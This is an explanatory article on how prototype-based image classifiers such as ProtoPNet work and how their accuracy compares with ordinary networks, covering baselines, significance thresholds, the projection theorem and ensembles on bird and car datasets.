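# How prototype-based image classifiers compare in accuracy with unconstrained networks

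## How a prototype classifier works and how its accuracy is compared

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that labels an image by comparing parts of it with a stored set of examples. Given a photograph of a bird, it compares regions of the photograph with a typical head, wing or breast of each species and adds up the similarities for each species. A person can then read the prediction as a list of comparisons, each showing how closely a patch of the image resembles a particular training photograph. An ordinary image classifier can't be read this way, because its last layer multiplies hundreds or thousands of numerical features by learned weights, and most of those features have no clear meaning that a person could check.

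Because the classifier computes its decision from these comparisons, the explanation cannot diverge from the decision. But the comparisons also restrict what the network can compute, so it might well make more mistakes than an unconstrained network. Research on how many more began with *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the "prototypical part network", or ProtoPNet, and appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. Most later models change one part of ProtoPNet and keep the rest.

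### From image to class scores

*This Looks Better than That* (2024), which rebuilt several of these models in one code framework, ProtoPNeXt, divides them all into an embedding layer, a prototype layer and a prediction head. The embedding layer is mostly the backbone, a network such as ResNet or DenseNet already trained to recognise images on a larger dataset. Most designs keep adjusting its weights during training, though some recent ones freeze them. In ProtoPNet, the backbone turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid of cells called patches, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

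A prototype is a vector of the same length as one cell. ProtoPNet keeps 10 for each class, which makes 2,000 for 200 bird species, and it compares every prototype with every patch. For a patch z and a prototype p, the comparison starts from the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and turns it into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small positive constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is largest when the patch and prototype coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The 49 similarities for one prototype form a map, and enlarging the map and laying it over the original photograph shows where the match lies. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value in the map as the prototype's similarity score for the image, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the picture.

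In the last step, the classifier computes a weighted sum of all the prototype scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. At the start of training, ProtoPNet sets the weight between a prototype and its own class to 1 and the weights between that prototype and all other classes to −0.5.

The example below uses two classes and four prototypes to show the arithmetic. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues give a similarity of 3.954 with a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 with the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar-looking species. The two wing scores are invented, and the distances are calculated from the formula with ε set to 0.0001.

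| Prototype | Squared distance to nearest patch | Similarity score | Weight for clay-coloured | Weight for Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured head | 0.019 | 3.954 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clay-coloured wing | 0.156 | 2.000 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Brewer's head | 0.308 | 1.447 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Brewer's wing | 0.287 | 1.500 | −0.5 | 1 |

The clay-coloured total is 3.954 + 2.000 − 0.5 × (1.447 + 1.500), or 4.48. The Brewer's total is 1.447 + 1.500 − 0.5 × (3.954 + 2.000), or −0.03. The softmax function, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 99%.

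ProtoPNet trains in three stages, which can be repeated. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes are trained together while the last layer stays fixed. Two terms added to the classification loss pull at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of its own class and push all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch feature from a training image of its class, so the prototype can be shown as a piece of a real photograph. In the third, only the last layer's weights are trained.

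### Four constraints that could cost accuracy

The first is the maximum, which keeps a prototype's score from one grid cell and discards the other 48. An ordinary convolutional classifier usually averages its features over the whole grid, so a plumage texture spread across the body adds evidence from every cell it touches. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by replacing the average with a maximum in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional backbone with an ordinary classification layer and no prototypes. Accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points on CUB-200-2011 (bird species) and by 12.1 on Stanford Cars (car models), but only by 1.2 to 2.2 points on dogs, flowers and pets. In the paper's complete prototype model, whose prototypes are fixed, mutually perpendicular directions, the maximum did between 0.6 points worse and 1.6 points better than the average, depending on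 the dataset. So the loss comes from adding max pooling to a network that wasn't designed for it, and training the features around the maximum can remove most of that loss.

The second constraint is projection, which moves each prototype onto a real image patch. Training can place a prototype wherever it separates the classes best, perhaps at a blend of many sparrow heads that no single photograph contains, so projection changes its distance to every image. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much this can change the class scores in a simplified network where the weights between a prototype and other classes are zero. If projection moves the prototypes only slightly, the correct class's score can fall by at most m′ × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the assumptions allow. A wrong class's score can rise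 by at most the same amount, so a correct prediction doesn't change if the top two scores differ by at least twice that amount.

The theorem protects only images whose two leading scores are far apart. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with 10 prototypes per class the scores must differ by at least about 14. *This Looks Better than That* reports that projection can lower accuracy early in training and that the effect settles later, so its training procedure measures progress over several rounds of projection before stopping.

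A third restriction applies to the class weights. An ordinary last layer can use evidence against a class as freely as evidence for it. People find "this is a Brewer's sparrow because it lacks the features of forty other birds" a poor explanation, so prototype models discourage this kind of reasoning. ProtoPNet's final stage penalises the weights between a prototype and other classes until most are near zero. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes a stricter rule in PIP-Net, a 2023 model that allows only positive weights. PIP-Net also passes its scores through a logarithm, which favours classes that rely on few prototypes.

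In the toy example, setting the −0.5 weights to zero makes the totals 5.95 and 2.95, which shrinks the lead from 4.5 to 3.0 and lowers the probability from 99% to 95%. The bird still gets the right label, but a closer case might not. Chen and colleagues report that the final stage improves accuracy. That gain is over the fixed starting weights, so it doesn't show how accurate an unpenalised layer would have been.

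Finally, the number of prototypes can affect accuracy. Designers use few prototypes so that a person can look through them, which leaves only a handful of examples to represent a species whose males, females and juveniles look different. ProtoPNet has 10 per class, while ProtoPool, a 2022 model, lets classes share prototypes from a common pool. Carretero and colleagues varied the number in their own model. With one prototype per class, the model averaged 1.04 points below the unconstrained network over five datasets. With 3, 5 or 10, it averaged 1.25 points above, and the largest number was generally not the best.

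That last result is a reason not to assume that constraints always reduce accuracy. Fine-grained datasets are small, so a restriction that stops a network from memorising its training photographs may help as much as it hurts. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and the result depends on the data and on the network used for comparison.

### The datasets

Most comparisons use fine-grained datasets, whose classes closely resemble one another. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the model gives the correct class the highest score.

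| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 5,994 | 5,794 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | 8,144 | 8,041 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 dog breeds | 12,000 | 8,580 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 flower categories | 1,020, plus 1,020 for validation | 6,149 |
| ImageNet (ImageNet-1k) | 1,000 general categories | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation set) |

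The bird dataset, often shortened to CUB, is the field's standard test. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue splits it almost evenly between training and test images, which leaves about 30 training photographs per species. Stanford Cars has about 40 per class, and a class is typically a make, model and year, such as a 2012 BMW M3 coupe, according to the catalogue. Oxford Flowers has the most uneven split in the catalogue, with 10 training images per class and a test set six times the size of the training set. Unlike these datasets, ImageNet has classes ranging from animals to household objects. It has well over a thousand training images per class, and with 10 prototypes for each of its 1,000 classes, a model would need 10,000 in total.

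Every CUB photograph comes with a bounding box around the bird. Some experiments crop each image to that box before training and testing, and others use the whole photograph. Full images are harder to classify because the bird may fill only a small part of the image and the background can mislead the model. Prototype models have a further problem, because a small bird occupies few cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and *This Looks Better than That* notes that one "part" can then cover much of the animal.

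These datasets have so few photographs per class that almost nobody trains a backbone on them from scratch. The usual starting point is a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, which may already include some of the test photographs. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet's. The problem is worse for Stanford Dogs because its makers built it from ImageNet images, according to TensorFlow's entry for the dataset. When two models share the same pretrained backbone, the overlap probably raises both scores, and it distorts their absolute scores more than the difference between them.

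### What makes a gap meaningful

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the unconstrained baseline minus that of the prototype model, in percentage points, on the same test set. The baseline has the same backbone as the prototype model but an ordinary classification layer. If the baseline scores 82% and the prototype model 80%, the gap is 2 points. A negative gap means that the prototype model was more accurate.

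The subtraction isolates the effect of prototypes only if the two models differ in nothing else. Six things in particular have to match:

- The backbone. Under one training recipe, Carretero and colleagues measured ordinary networks on birds at anything from 72.6% (ResNet-50) to 84.2% (ConvNeXt-Tiny). That spread of 11.6 points is larger than most of the gaps that anyone reports for prototypes.
- The pretraining weights. The ResNet-50 in *This Looks Better than That* started from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and the study's other backbones started from ImageNet. A head start on wildlife is worth a lot in a test on birds.
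- Cropping. Chen and colleagues list published results for models in both settings. One built on class activation maps, which highlight the region behind a decision, scored 70.5% with bounding boxes and 63.0% on full images. For a stronger model, B-CNN, the figures were 85.1% and 84.1%. No fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other.
- Tuning effort. Learning rates, loss weights and training length all move accuracy, and a researcher naturally spends more time on the new model than on the old one.
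- The number of networks. Adding the class scores of several separately trained networks usually raises accuracy, with or without prototypes. An ensemble of prototype models set against a single baseline therefore mixes two effects.
- The data used to select the model. A researcher who trains many versions and reports the one with the best test score has let the test set choose the winner.

The fourth condition is hard to satisfy because giving both models the same training recipe does not guarantee equal tuning. Carretero and colleagues trained every model for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) at one learning rate. On birds, their smallest ordinary ConvNeXt network scored 84.2%, while the larger Small and Base versions scored 81.7% and 82.1%. Larger backbones of one family normally do better, so the recipe probably suited these two poorly. The prototype model beat the Small and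 Base baselines by 3.9 and 4.2 points but the smallest by only 1.4, and some of the extra margin may reflect weak baselines.

*This Looks Better than That* measured the effect of the last condition directly. It held back 10% of CUB's training images as a validation set, then reported both the test accuracy of the model that did best on validation and the best test accuracy of any model in the search. For its standard prototypes on six backbones, picking by test accuracy added between 0.2 and 2.1 points. The largest increase was for DenseNet-121, from 75.5% to 77.6%, with no change in method. Picking this way for only one side of a comparison can create an accuracy gap or hide one.

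### How large a gap has to be

Even when a comparison meets every condition, a different test set of the same size would have given slightly different scores. For a model with true accuracy p tested on n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,794), or about 0.5 percentage points, on CUB's 5,794 test images and about 0.2 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

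The gap between two measured accuracies has a larger error than either accuracy alone, because both contribute to it. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap on CUB would be about 0.74 points, and the gap would need to reach roughly 1.5 points to be significant at the conventional 95% level. On ImageNet, it would need to reach about 0.5 points.

However, two models tested on the same photographs do not make independent errors, since both tend to fail on the blurred and badly lit ones. The thresholds therefore depend on how often exactly one model is right. If that happens on 10% of the images, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 points on CUB and 0.3 on ImageNet. When a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers do not know that share, so a CUB gap below 0.8 points is weak evidence of a difference and one between 0.8 and 1.5 is ambiguous.

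Chen and colleagues trained each bird model three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points between runs. These deviations reflect differences in random starting weights and data order. Averaging the runs does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test photographs, because all three runs use the same ones.

One percentage point on CUB, the bird dataset, is about 58 photographs. By the stricter calculation, which treats the models' errors as independent, the 2.5-point lead of Carretero and colleagues' prototype model over its ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline on cars is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 1.4-point lead on birds is borderline. That lead falls just short of the 1.5-point threshold worked out above for 80% accuracy, but the threshold drops to about 1.3 points at the two models' accuracies of 84.2% and 85.6%. The half-point lead on flowers is about 31 of 6,149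 photographs, a difference chance could easily produce.

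## ProtoPNet in 2019: one network against its own backbone

Chen and colleagues trained their own baselines. For each of six backbones, they trained a ProtoPNet and an ordinary network without the prototype layer. The backbones were VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. The numbers are layer counts, and VGG is the oldest of the three designs. Both networks learned from the same bird photographs, cropped to the bounding box and augmented with many slightly altered copies of each one.

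The table lists the backbones from weakest baseline to strongest. Each accuracy is the mean of three runs, shown with its standard deviation, and the last column gives the gap as a share of the 5,794 test photographs.

| Backbone | Baseline (%) | ProtoPNet (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Gap in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 ± 0.2 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | −1.5 | −87 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 ± 0.4 | 78.0 ± 0.2 | −2.9 | −168 |
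| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 ± 0.1 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 3.5 | 203 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 2.1 | 122 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | 79.2 ± 0.1 | 3.1 | 180 |

ProtoPNet beat its baseline only on the two VGG networks, which were the weakest baselines, more than 5 points below the next one. On the other four backbones, the ordinary network was more accurate by an average of 2.25 points. The average gap over all six is only 0.8 points because the gains on the VGG networks offset part of the losses on the stronger backbones.

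A better backbone also helped ProtoPNet much less than it helped the baseline. Moving from VGG-19 to ResNet-34 raised the baseline's accuracy by 7.2 points and ProtoPNet's by 1.2. Five of the six ProtoPNets scored between 78.0% and 80.2%, so perhaps the prototype layer limited accuracy to about 80% under this training recipe, though six backbones are too few to establish that.

The VGG gains may have little to do with prototypes. A standard VGG network ends in large fully connected layers that hold most of its weights, and ProtoPNet keeps only the convolutional layers below them. Chen and colleagues describe the baselines only as models without the prototype layer. If the VGG baselines kept the large layers, they had far more weights to fit to about 6,000 original photographs, and ProtoPNet may have scored higher because it dropped those layers. A VGG baseline with simple averaging and one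 linear layer in place of the large layers would show whether this explains the gains.

### Is a loss of 3.5 points "comparable"?

Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of model comparable in accuracy and put the loss at no more than 3.5 points. That figure is the largest gap in their results, not a tolerance they set beforehand.

Most of the gaps are too large for random variation between runs to explain. For ResNet-152, the standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 points give the difference between the two averages a standard error of √((0.4² + 0.3²)/3), or 0.29 points. The 3.5-point gap is twelve times that. By the same calculation, four of the other gaps are at least nine standard errors. DenseNet-121's gap of 0.3 points is a little over two standard errors, which could be luck with three runs of each model.

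The gaps on VGG-19, ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 also exceed about 1.5 points, the strict threshold above which a gap is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of test photographs. VGG-16's gain is borderline.

The loss looks bigger as a relative increase in errors. The ordinary ResNet-152 mislabelled 18.5% of the test photographs and its ProtoPNet mislabelled 22.0%, about 19% more. The gap is smaller between the most accurate networks of each kind, which have different backbones. The ordinary ResNet-34 reached 82.3% accuracy and the DenseNet-121 ProtoPNet reached 80.2%, a difference of 2.1 points.

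### Distance from the best bird classifiers

The most accurate models of the time used attention, a learned focus on certain regions of an image. Chen and colleagues list MA-CNN, which attends to several parts at once, at 86.5% on full images. RA-CNN, which uses a second network to select the next region, scored 85.3%.

The best single ProtoPNet on cropped images scored 80.2%, which is 6.3 points below MA-CNN. That understates the gap, because ProtoPNet had the help of bounding boxes. Chen and colleagues also trained three ProtoPNets on full images, and these scored 72.7% (VGG-19), 74.4% (DenseNet-121) and 75.7% (DenseNet-161). The best of them trailed MA-CNN by 10.8 points and beat only one of the nine other models with full-image scores in the paper, the one that uses class activation maps.

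These three ProtoPNets scored between 4.4 and 5.8 points lower on full images than on cropped ones. MG-CNN, an attention model tested in both settings, scored 1.3 points lower. The three ProtoPNet scores have no ordinary full-image baselines to compare with, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from prototypes and how much from the backbones. ProtoPNet does better among models that use bounding boxes. Its 80.2% is ahead of Part R-CNN (76.4%) and PS-CNN (76.2%), both of which also needed people to mark the parts of each bird.

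The 10.8 points measure how much accuracy a user would have given up in 2019 by choosing a single ProtoPNet over the best available model. They don't isolate the effect of prototypes, because these rivals differ from ProtoPNet in almost everything. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Chen and colleagues wrote that RA-CNN performed "slightly better" and asked for a longer discussion of the trade-off. That description fits the combined networks, in which Chen and colleagues added up the scores of three ProtoPNets, but the best single ProtoPNet was 9.6 points behind RA-CNN on full images. None of the reviewers asked about the loss of accuracy against the baselines.

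### Stanford Cars

For cars, the main paper reports that the accuracy of ProtoPNet and its baseline differs by at most 3 percentage points, or 241 of the 8,041 test photographs. Chance could account for about 1 point. The 3-point limit applies in either direction, so it doesn't show on which backbones, if any, ProtoPNet was more accurate. The scores for each backbone are in the supplement.

In *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020) re-ran ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone and quoted 86.1%, a score from the supplement, as the original result. If that figure is for the same backbone, the 3-point bound puts the ordinary ResNet-34 between 83.1% and 89.1%. MA-CNN scored 92.8% on this dataset, 6.7 points above that ProtoPNet.

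### What the projection theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues' bound on how far projection can shift the class scores covers only images that the network already labels correctly beforehand. It also rests on four conditions:

- The image patch nearest to each prototype before projection is still the nearest one afterwards.
- No prototype moves far relative to its distance from that patch. For the correct class, the movement is at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times the distance, and the distance is at most √(1 − δ). The movement limit for the other classes is slightly tighter.
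- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- Each class score is the plain sum of the similarities to that class's own prototypes, with zero weight on all the others.

The proof for the correct class takes a few lines. Let d be the distance from a prototype to its nearest patch before projection and d′ the distance after it. From the similarity formula, the similarity falls by

log( (d² + 1)/(d′² + 1) × (d′² + ε)/(d² + ε) )

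The distance can grow by no more than the prototype moves, so d′ is at most √(1 + δ) × d, and the second fraction is at most 1 + δ. The first fraction is at most d² + 1, which the second condition limits to 2 − δ. Each prototype's score can therefore fall by at most log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the class score by at most m′ times that. A similar argument limits how far the score of a wrong class can rise.

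The bound is loose. As δ approaches zero, the second condition allows the correct class's prototypes almost no movement, so their similarities hardly change. Yet the bound stays near m′ × log 2, or 6.9 for ten prototypes, because the limit on the first fraction leaves out d′. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) never exceeds 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class the theorem requires a lead of between about 14 and 16.2.

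Some predictions may well have such a lead. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has similarity scores of 6.499 with a head prototype and 4.392 with a wing prototype of the right species, and other prototypes add to the total. But the runner-up's total also includes similarity scores, and the lead would probably be too small when two sparrow species have close totals.

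The last condition appears to exclude ProtoPNet, which starts with weights of −0.5 between prototypes and other classes, but this doesn't matter at the first projection. If S is the sum of similarities for a class's own prototypes and T the sum for all prototypes, the class score is S − 0.5(T − S), or 1.5S − 0.5T. T is the same for every class, so the classes rank as they would on S alone. This reasoning no longer applies once training has adjusted the last layer, and ProtoPNet can go through several rounds of projection.

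The theorem gives a limit on lost accuracy only if we know the share of test photographs with a large enough lead, and the main paper doesn't report that share. The theorem also compares a ProtoPNet only with itself just before projection, when the gap to the ordinary network could already be wide.

### Later re-runs

Researchers who retrained ProtoPNet got lower scores, sometimes much lower. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) trained it to test whether the highlighted patches are the ones that matter to the network. They ran the original code with its default settings for 50 epochs. Their VGG-19 ProtoPNet reached 75.1% on cropped birds, 2.9 points below the 2019 figure and equal to the 2019 VGG-19 baseline. That would erase the larger of ProtoPNet's two wins, but they report no baseline of their own,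 which might also have scored lower.

Xu-Darme and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, which Chen and colleagues had not used, and got 72.5% on cropped birds. All six ProtoPNets from 2019 did better, including those on the smaller ResNet-34 and the larger ResNet-152. On cars, Xu-Darme and colleagues got 71.4%, nearly 15 points below the 86.1% in the original supplement. ProtoPNet's default settings may suit ResNet-50 badly, or 50 epochs may have been too few. Either is more likely than a problem with the backbone itself, because in the same study ProtoTree, a 2021 model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, reached 83.2% on cars with a ResNet-50 after 100 epochs.

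Chong and colleagues include an ordinary ResNet-34 as a baseline in their comparison of ProtoPNet with their own prototype models. For lack of time, they used only the first 50 of the 196 car classes. ProtoPNet scored 69.2% and the ResNet-34 scored 70.0%. The 0.8-point gap is about 16 of the 2,010 test photographs, and with so few photographs, a gap smaller than about 2.8 points could be due to chance. The two models therefore nearly tied, but both scored far below the accuracy originally reported for ProtoPNet.

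They give two reasons for the low scores. They held back 10% of the training images as a validation set, which they used to stop training and to pick the best model. Since the procedure makes 29 altered copies of every training photograph, each one held back removes 30 images from training. The other reason is that the first 50 classes are harder than the rest. To support this, they trained ProtoPNet on different sets of classes, with and without the held-back images:

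| Classes in training | Classes in the test | 10% held back (%) | 2019 procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | First 50 | 69.2 | 72.7 |
| Last 146 | Last 146 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| All 196 | All 196 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| All 196 | First 50 | 78.0 | 80.0 |

Holding back a tenth of the images lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on the full dataset and by 3.5 points on the first 50 classes. The re-run with the 2019 procedure and all the classes came within 0.8 points of the original 86.1%, so this result replicates.

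The explanation about harder classes is incomplete. The network trained on all 196 classes scored 78.0% on photographs from the first 50, while the one trained on only those 50 scored 69.2%. More classes should make the choice harder, so the 8.8-point improvement probably comes from the additional training images. The 50-class experiment tested ProtoPNet and its baseline when both were short of data, and the small gap between them may not carry over to the full dataset.

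The same study also compared the two networks on other kinds of images, using ResNet-50 for both. On LSUN, which has ten types of scene such as bedrooms and classrooms, ProtoPNet was 82.5% accurate and the ordinary network 80.1%. On PCam, a set of tissue images with and without tumours, ProtoPNet was 83.4% accurate and the ordinary network 80.5%. But on PCam the ordinary network was better at ranking images by how likely they were to contain a tumour, with a 0.914 chance of ranking a random tumour image above a random healthy one, against 0.882 for ProtoPNet. The baselines were also weak for the field. Chong and colleagues cite a specialised model that reached 91.8% on LSUN, though they trained on only a subset of that dataset.

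It is also unclear how Chen and colleagues chose when to stop training. According to Chong and colleagues, Chen's group looked at accuracy on the training images and at the two extra loss terms. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues list corrections to ProtoPNet and its successors, including checking progress during training on a validation set instead of the test set. These accounts can both be true if the code measured test accuracy during training but the researchers used other criteria to decide when to stop. If test accuracy did influence which ProtoPNets they reported, the 2019 scores are somewhat too high, and the gaps between ProtoPNet and the baselines are too small unless the baselines had the same advantage.

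### More training and better explanations

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even their combined networks are less accurate than the best models. They say that more extensive training might reduce the gap, and that the network's explanations already make it more transparent.

The re-runs make the first part of this plausible, since the same VGG-19 design scored 75.1% when one group trained it and 78.0% when another did. Later researchers tested it directly by re-tuning ProtoPNet. But extra training effort can improve an ordinary network too, so a more accurate ProtoPNet doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between the two.

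Whether the explanations make up for the remaining loss in accuracy depends on how people use them. On ResNet-152, ProtoPNet misclassified about 1,275 test photographs and the ordinary network about 1,072. A person working with ProtoPNet would have to correct about one in six of its mistakes, without overruling any correct answers, to match the ordinary network alone. Chen and colleagues illustrate the explanations with examples but don't measure whether people can do this.

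Carmichael and colleagues also dispute that the explanations show what they appear to show. ProtoPNet draws a box around the top 5% of the similarity map, for instance around a bird's head. But in most of the backbones used for these models, each cell of the feature map depends on every pixel in the image. Even in VGG-19, which had the lowest figure they found, a cell depends on about 70% of the image on average. A high similarity to a "head" could therefore come partly from the wing, or from the branch the bird is sitting on.

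## Combining several prototype networks to match standard models

Chen and colleagues also claim that ProtoPNet can match some of the best bird classifiers of its time, although no single ProtoPNet came close. They base this claim on ensembles, which add up the class scores of several separately trained networks. Later papers on prototype models also use ensembles to make similar claims.

### Why adding scores raises accuracy

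An ensemble predicts the class with the highest summed score. The example below uses invented scores from three networks for a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow.

| Network | Score for clay-coloured | Score for Brewer's | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4.1 | 4.5 | Brewer's |
| ResNet-34 | 5.2 | 3.9 | Clay-coloured |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.2 | 4.5 | Brewer's |
| Sum | 13.5 | 12.9 | Clay-coloured |

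Two of the three networks are narrowly wrong, but the ResNet-34 is right by a wide enough margin that adding the scores gives the correct species. A simple vote would have chosen the Brewer's sparrow. One confident mistake can also outweigh two narrow correct answers, so adding scores helps only if the networks are right more often than wrong and don't all fail on the same photographs.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Call a network's lead the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the network is right when its lead is positive. Suppose that leads follow a bell curve across photographs, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the leads of any two networks have a correlation of ρ. The average lead of k networks has the same mean, but its standard deviation shrinks to

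σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

and fewer photographs fall below zero. A network with 80% accuracy has a mean lead of 0.84σ. Three such networks together reach about 93% if their leads are unrelated (ρ = 0), 85% if ρ is 0.5, and still only 80% if their leads are identical. With ρ at 0.5, five networks reach 86% and no number of networks can pass about 88%. The model ignores the fact that different networks may confuse a bird with different rival species, but it predicts that gains will shrink as networks are added and will be small for networks that resemble each other.

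### ProtoPNet's ensembles

Chen and colleagues combined their VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 ProtoPNets and tested them on cropped bird photographs. The combined model reached 84.8% accuracy, 4.6 points (about 267 photographs) above the best of the three alone. A single B-CNN, which has no interpretable parts, scored 85.1%. That is a difference of 17 photographs, so the two are effectively tied.

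On full images, an ensemble of the VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 prototype networks reached 80.8% accuracy. This was 5.1 points higher than its best member, the DenseNet-161, and cut the number of mislabelled photographs from about 1,408 to 1,112. The ensemble still trailed the leading models, B-CNN (84.1%) and MA-CNN (86.5%). Some later papers give its accuracy as 81.1%, which would still leave it behind both.

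The main paper doesn't explain how Chen and colleagues chose which networks to combine. On cropped images they left out DenseNet-161 and kept the weaker VGG-19. Perhaps they wanted one network from each family, since different designs should make different mistakes. But there are 20 ways to pick three networks out of six, and if they picked the trio with the best test accuracy, 84.8% is somewhat too high an estimate of accuracy on new images.

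On Stanford Cars, an ensemble of VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 ProtoPNets reached 91.4% accuracy, about the same as B-CNN (91.3%) but below RA-CNN (92.5%) and MA-CNN (92.8%). It misclassified about 113 more images than MA-CNN. Its ResNet-34 member reached 86.1% alone, 5.3 points less than the ensemble.

### Ensembles of later models

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a decision tree with a prototype at each branching point. An image goes one way or the other depending on how closely one of its patches matches the prototype, and the leaf it reaches holds a probability for each class. A ProtoTree ensemble averages these probabilities instead of adding raw scores. All the trees use a ResNet-50 and the same training images, so they differ mainly in their random starting values and the order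 of the data. Even so, an ensemble of five trees was 5.0 percentage points more accurate on birds than a single tree was on average.

*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced TesNet, which pushes the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to each other so that they capture different features. The TesNet scores here come from later papers that compare their own models with it.

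In *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021), each prototype has several parts that can shift position to fit the bird's pose. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents ST-ProtoPNet, which has two sets of prototypes. Training pulls the "support" prototypes of different classes close together, near the boundary between the classes, and pushes the "trivial" ones far apart. The two sets form separate branches on one shared backbone, and the model adds their scores, so a single ST-ProtoPNet already combines two classifiers.

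The table compares each ensemble with the best single network of the same kind, on any backbone, and with a single standard model. For ProtoTree, the single-network score is the mean of five trees.

| Model | Images | Single network (%) | Ensemble (%) | Standard model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | Full birds | 82.2 | 86.6 (three), 87.2 (five) | TASN, 87.0 |
| ProtoTree | Cars | 86.6 | 90.3 (three), 91.5 (five) | TASN, 93.8 |
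| TesNet | Cropped birds | 84.8 | 86.2 (three) | B-CNN, 85.1 |
| TesNet | Cropped cars | 92.6 | 93.1 (three) | ResNet-152, 92.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Full birds | 86.4 | 87.8 (five) | TASN, 87.0 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | Cropped birds | 86.1 | 87.9 (three), 88.1 (five) | B-CNN, 85.1 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | Full birds | 88.0 | 88.2 (three), 88.4 (five) | TASN, 87.0 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | Cropped cars | 92.7 | 93.8 (three) | ResNet-152, 92.8 |

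TASN is an attention model, and the ResNet-152 is an ordinary network that Wang and colleagues list as a baseline. On birds, all of these ensembles match or beat the standard model they are compared with, except TesNet's three networks on full images, which reach 83.5% against B-CNN's 84.1%. On cars, ProtoTree's five trees are 2.3 points, or about 185 photographs, behind TASN.

Nauta and colleagues compared models that take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so "state of the art" in these comparisons mostly means the best result at low resolution. They note that larger images have allowed accuracy of up to 90.4% on CUB.

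The gains shrink as the single networks improve. Combining five networks raised accuracy on birds by 5.0 points for ProtoTree, 1.4 for Deformable ProtoPNet, and 0.4 (about 23 photographs) for ST-ProtoPNet on full images. The last two gains are probably small because both models do far better with a ResNet-50 pretrained on wildlife photographs than with any other backbone, so the other networks have little to add. ST-ProtoPNet scores 88.0% with that backbone and at most 82.7% with any other. Donnelly and colleagues don't name the five backbones in their Deformable ProtoPNet ensemble.

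Going from three networks to five adds even less accuracy. ProtoTree gains 0.6 points on birds and ST-ProtoPNet gains 0.2, while ProtoPool goes from 87.5% to 87.6% on cropped birds.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the networks need to differ by training versions of their model, on six backbones, in which both branches learned the same type of prototype. Two branches of the same type were 0 to 0.6 points more accurate than a single network of that type. Combining the two different types gained 0.5 to 1.4 points over a single network with support prototypes. Both gains are much smaller than the 4.6 points from combining ProtoPNet's three separate networks, as one would expect when the branches share a backbone and use the same features.

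### The missing ensemble of ordinary networks

To separate the effect of prototypes from the effect of combining networks, a researcher needs four accuracy scores on the same backbones, for a single network and an ensemble, each with and without prototypes. Chen and colleagues reported three of these for cropped bird images. With VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, the ordinary networks averaged 79.3%, the ProtoPNets averaged 79.1%, and the ProtoPNet ensemble reached 84.8%. The main paper doesn't report a score for the three ordinary networks combined.

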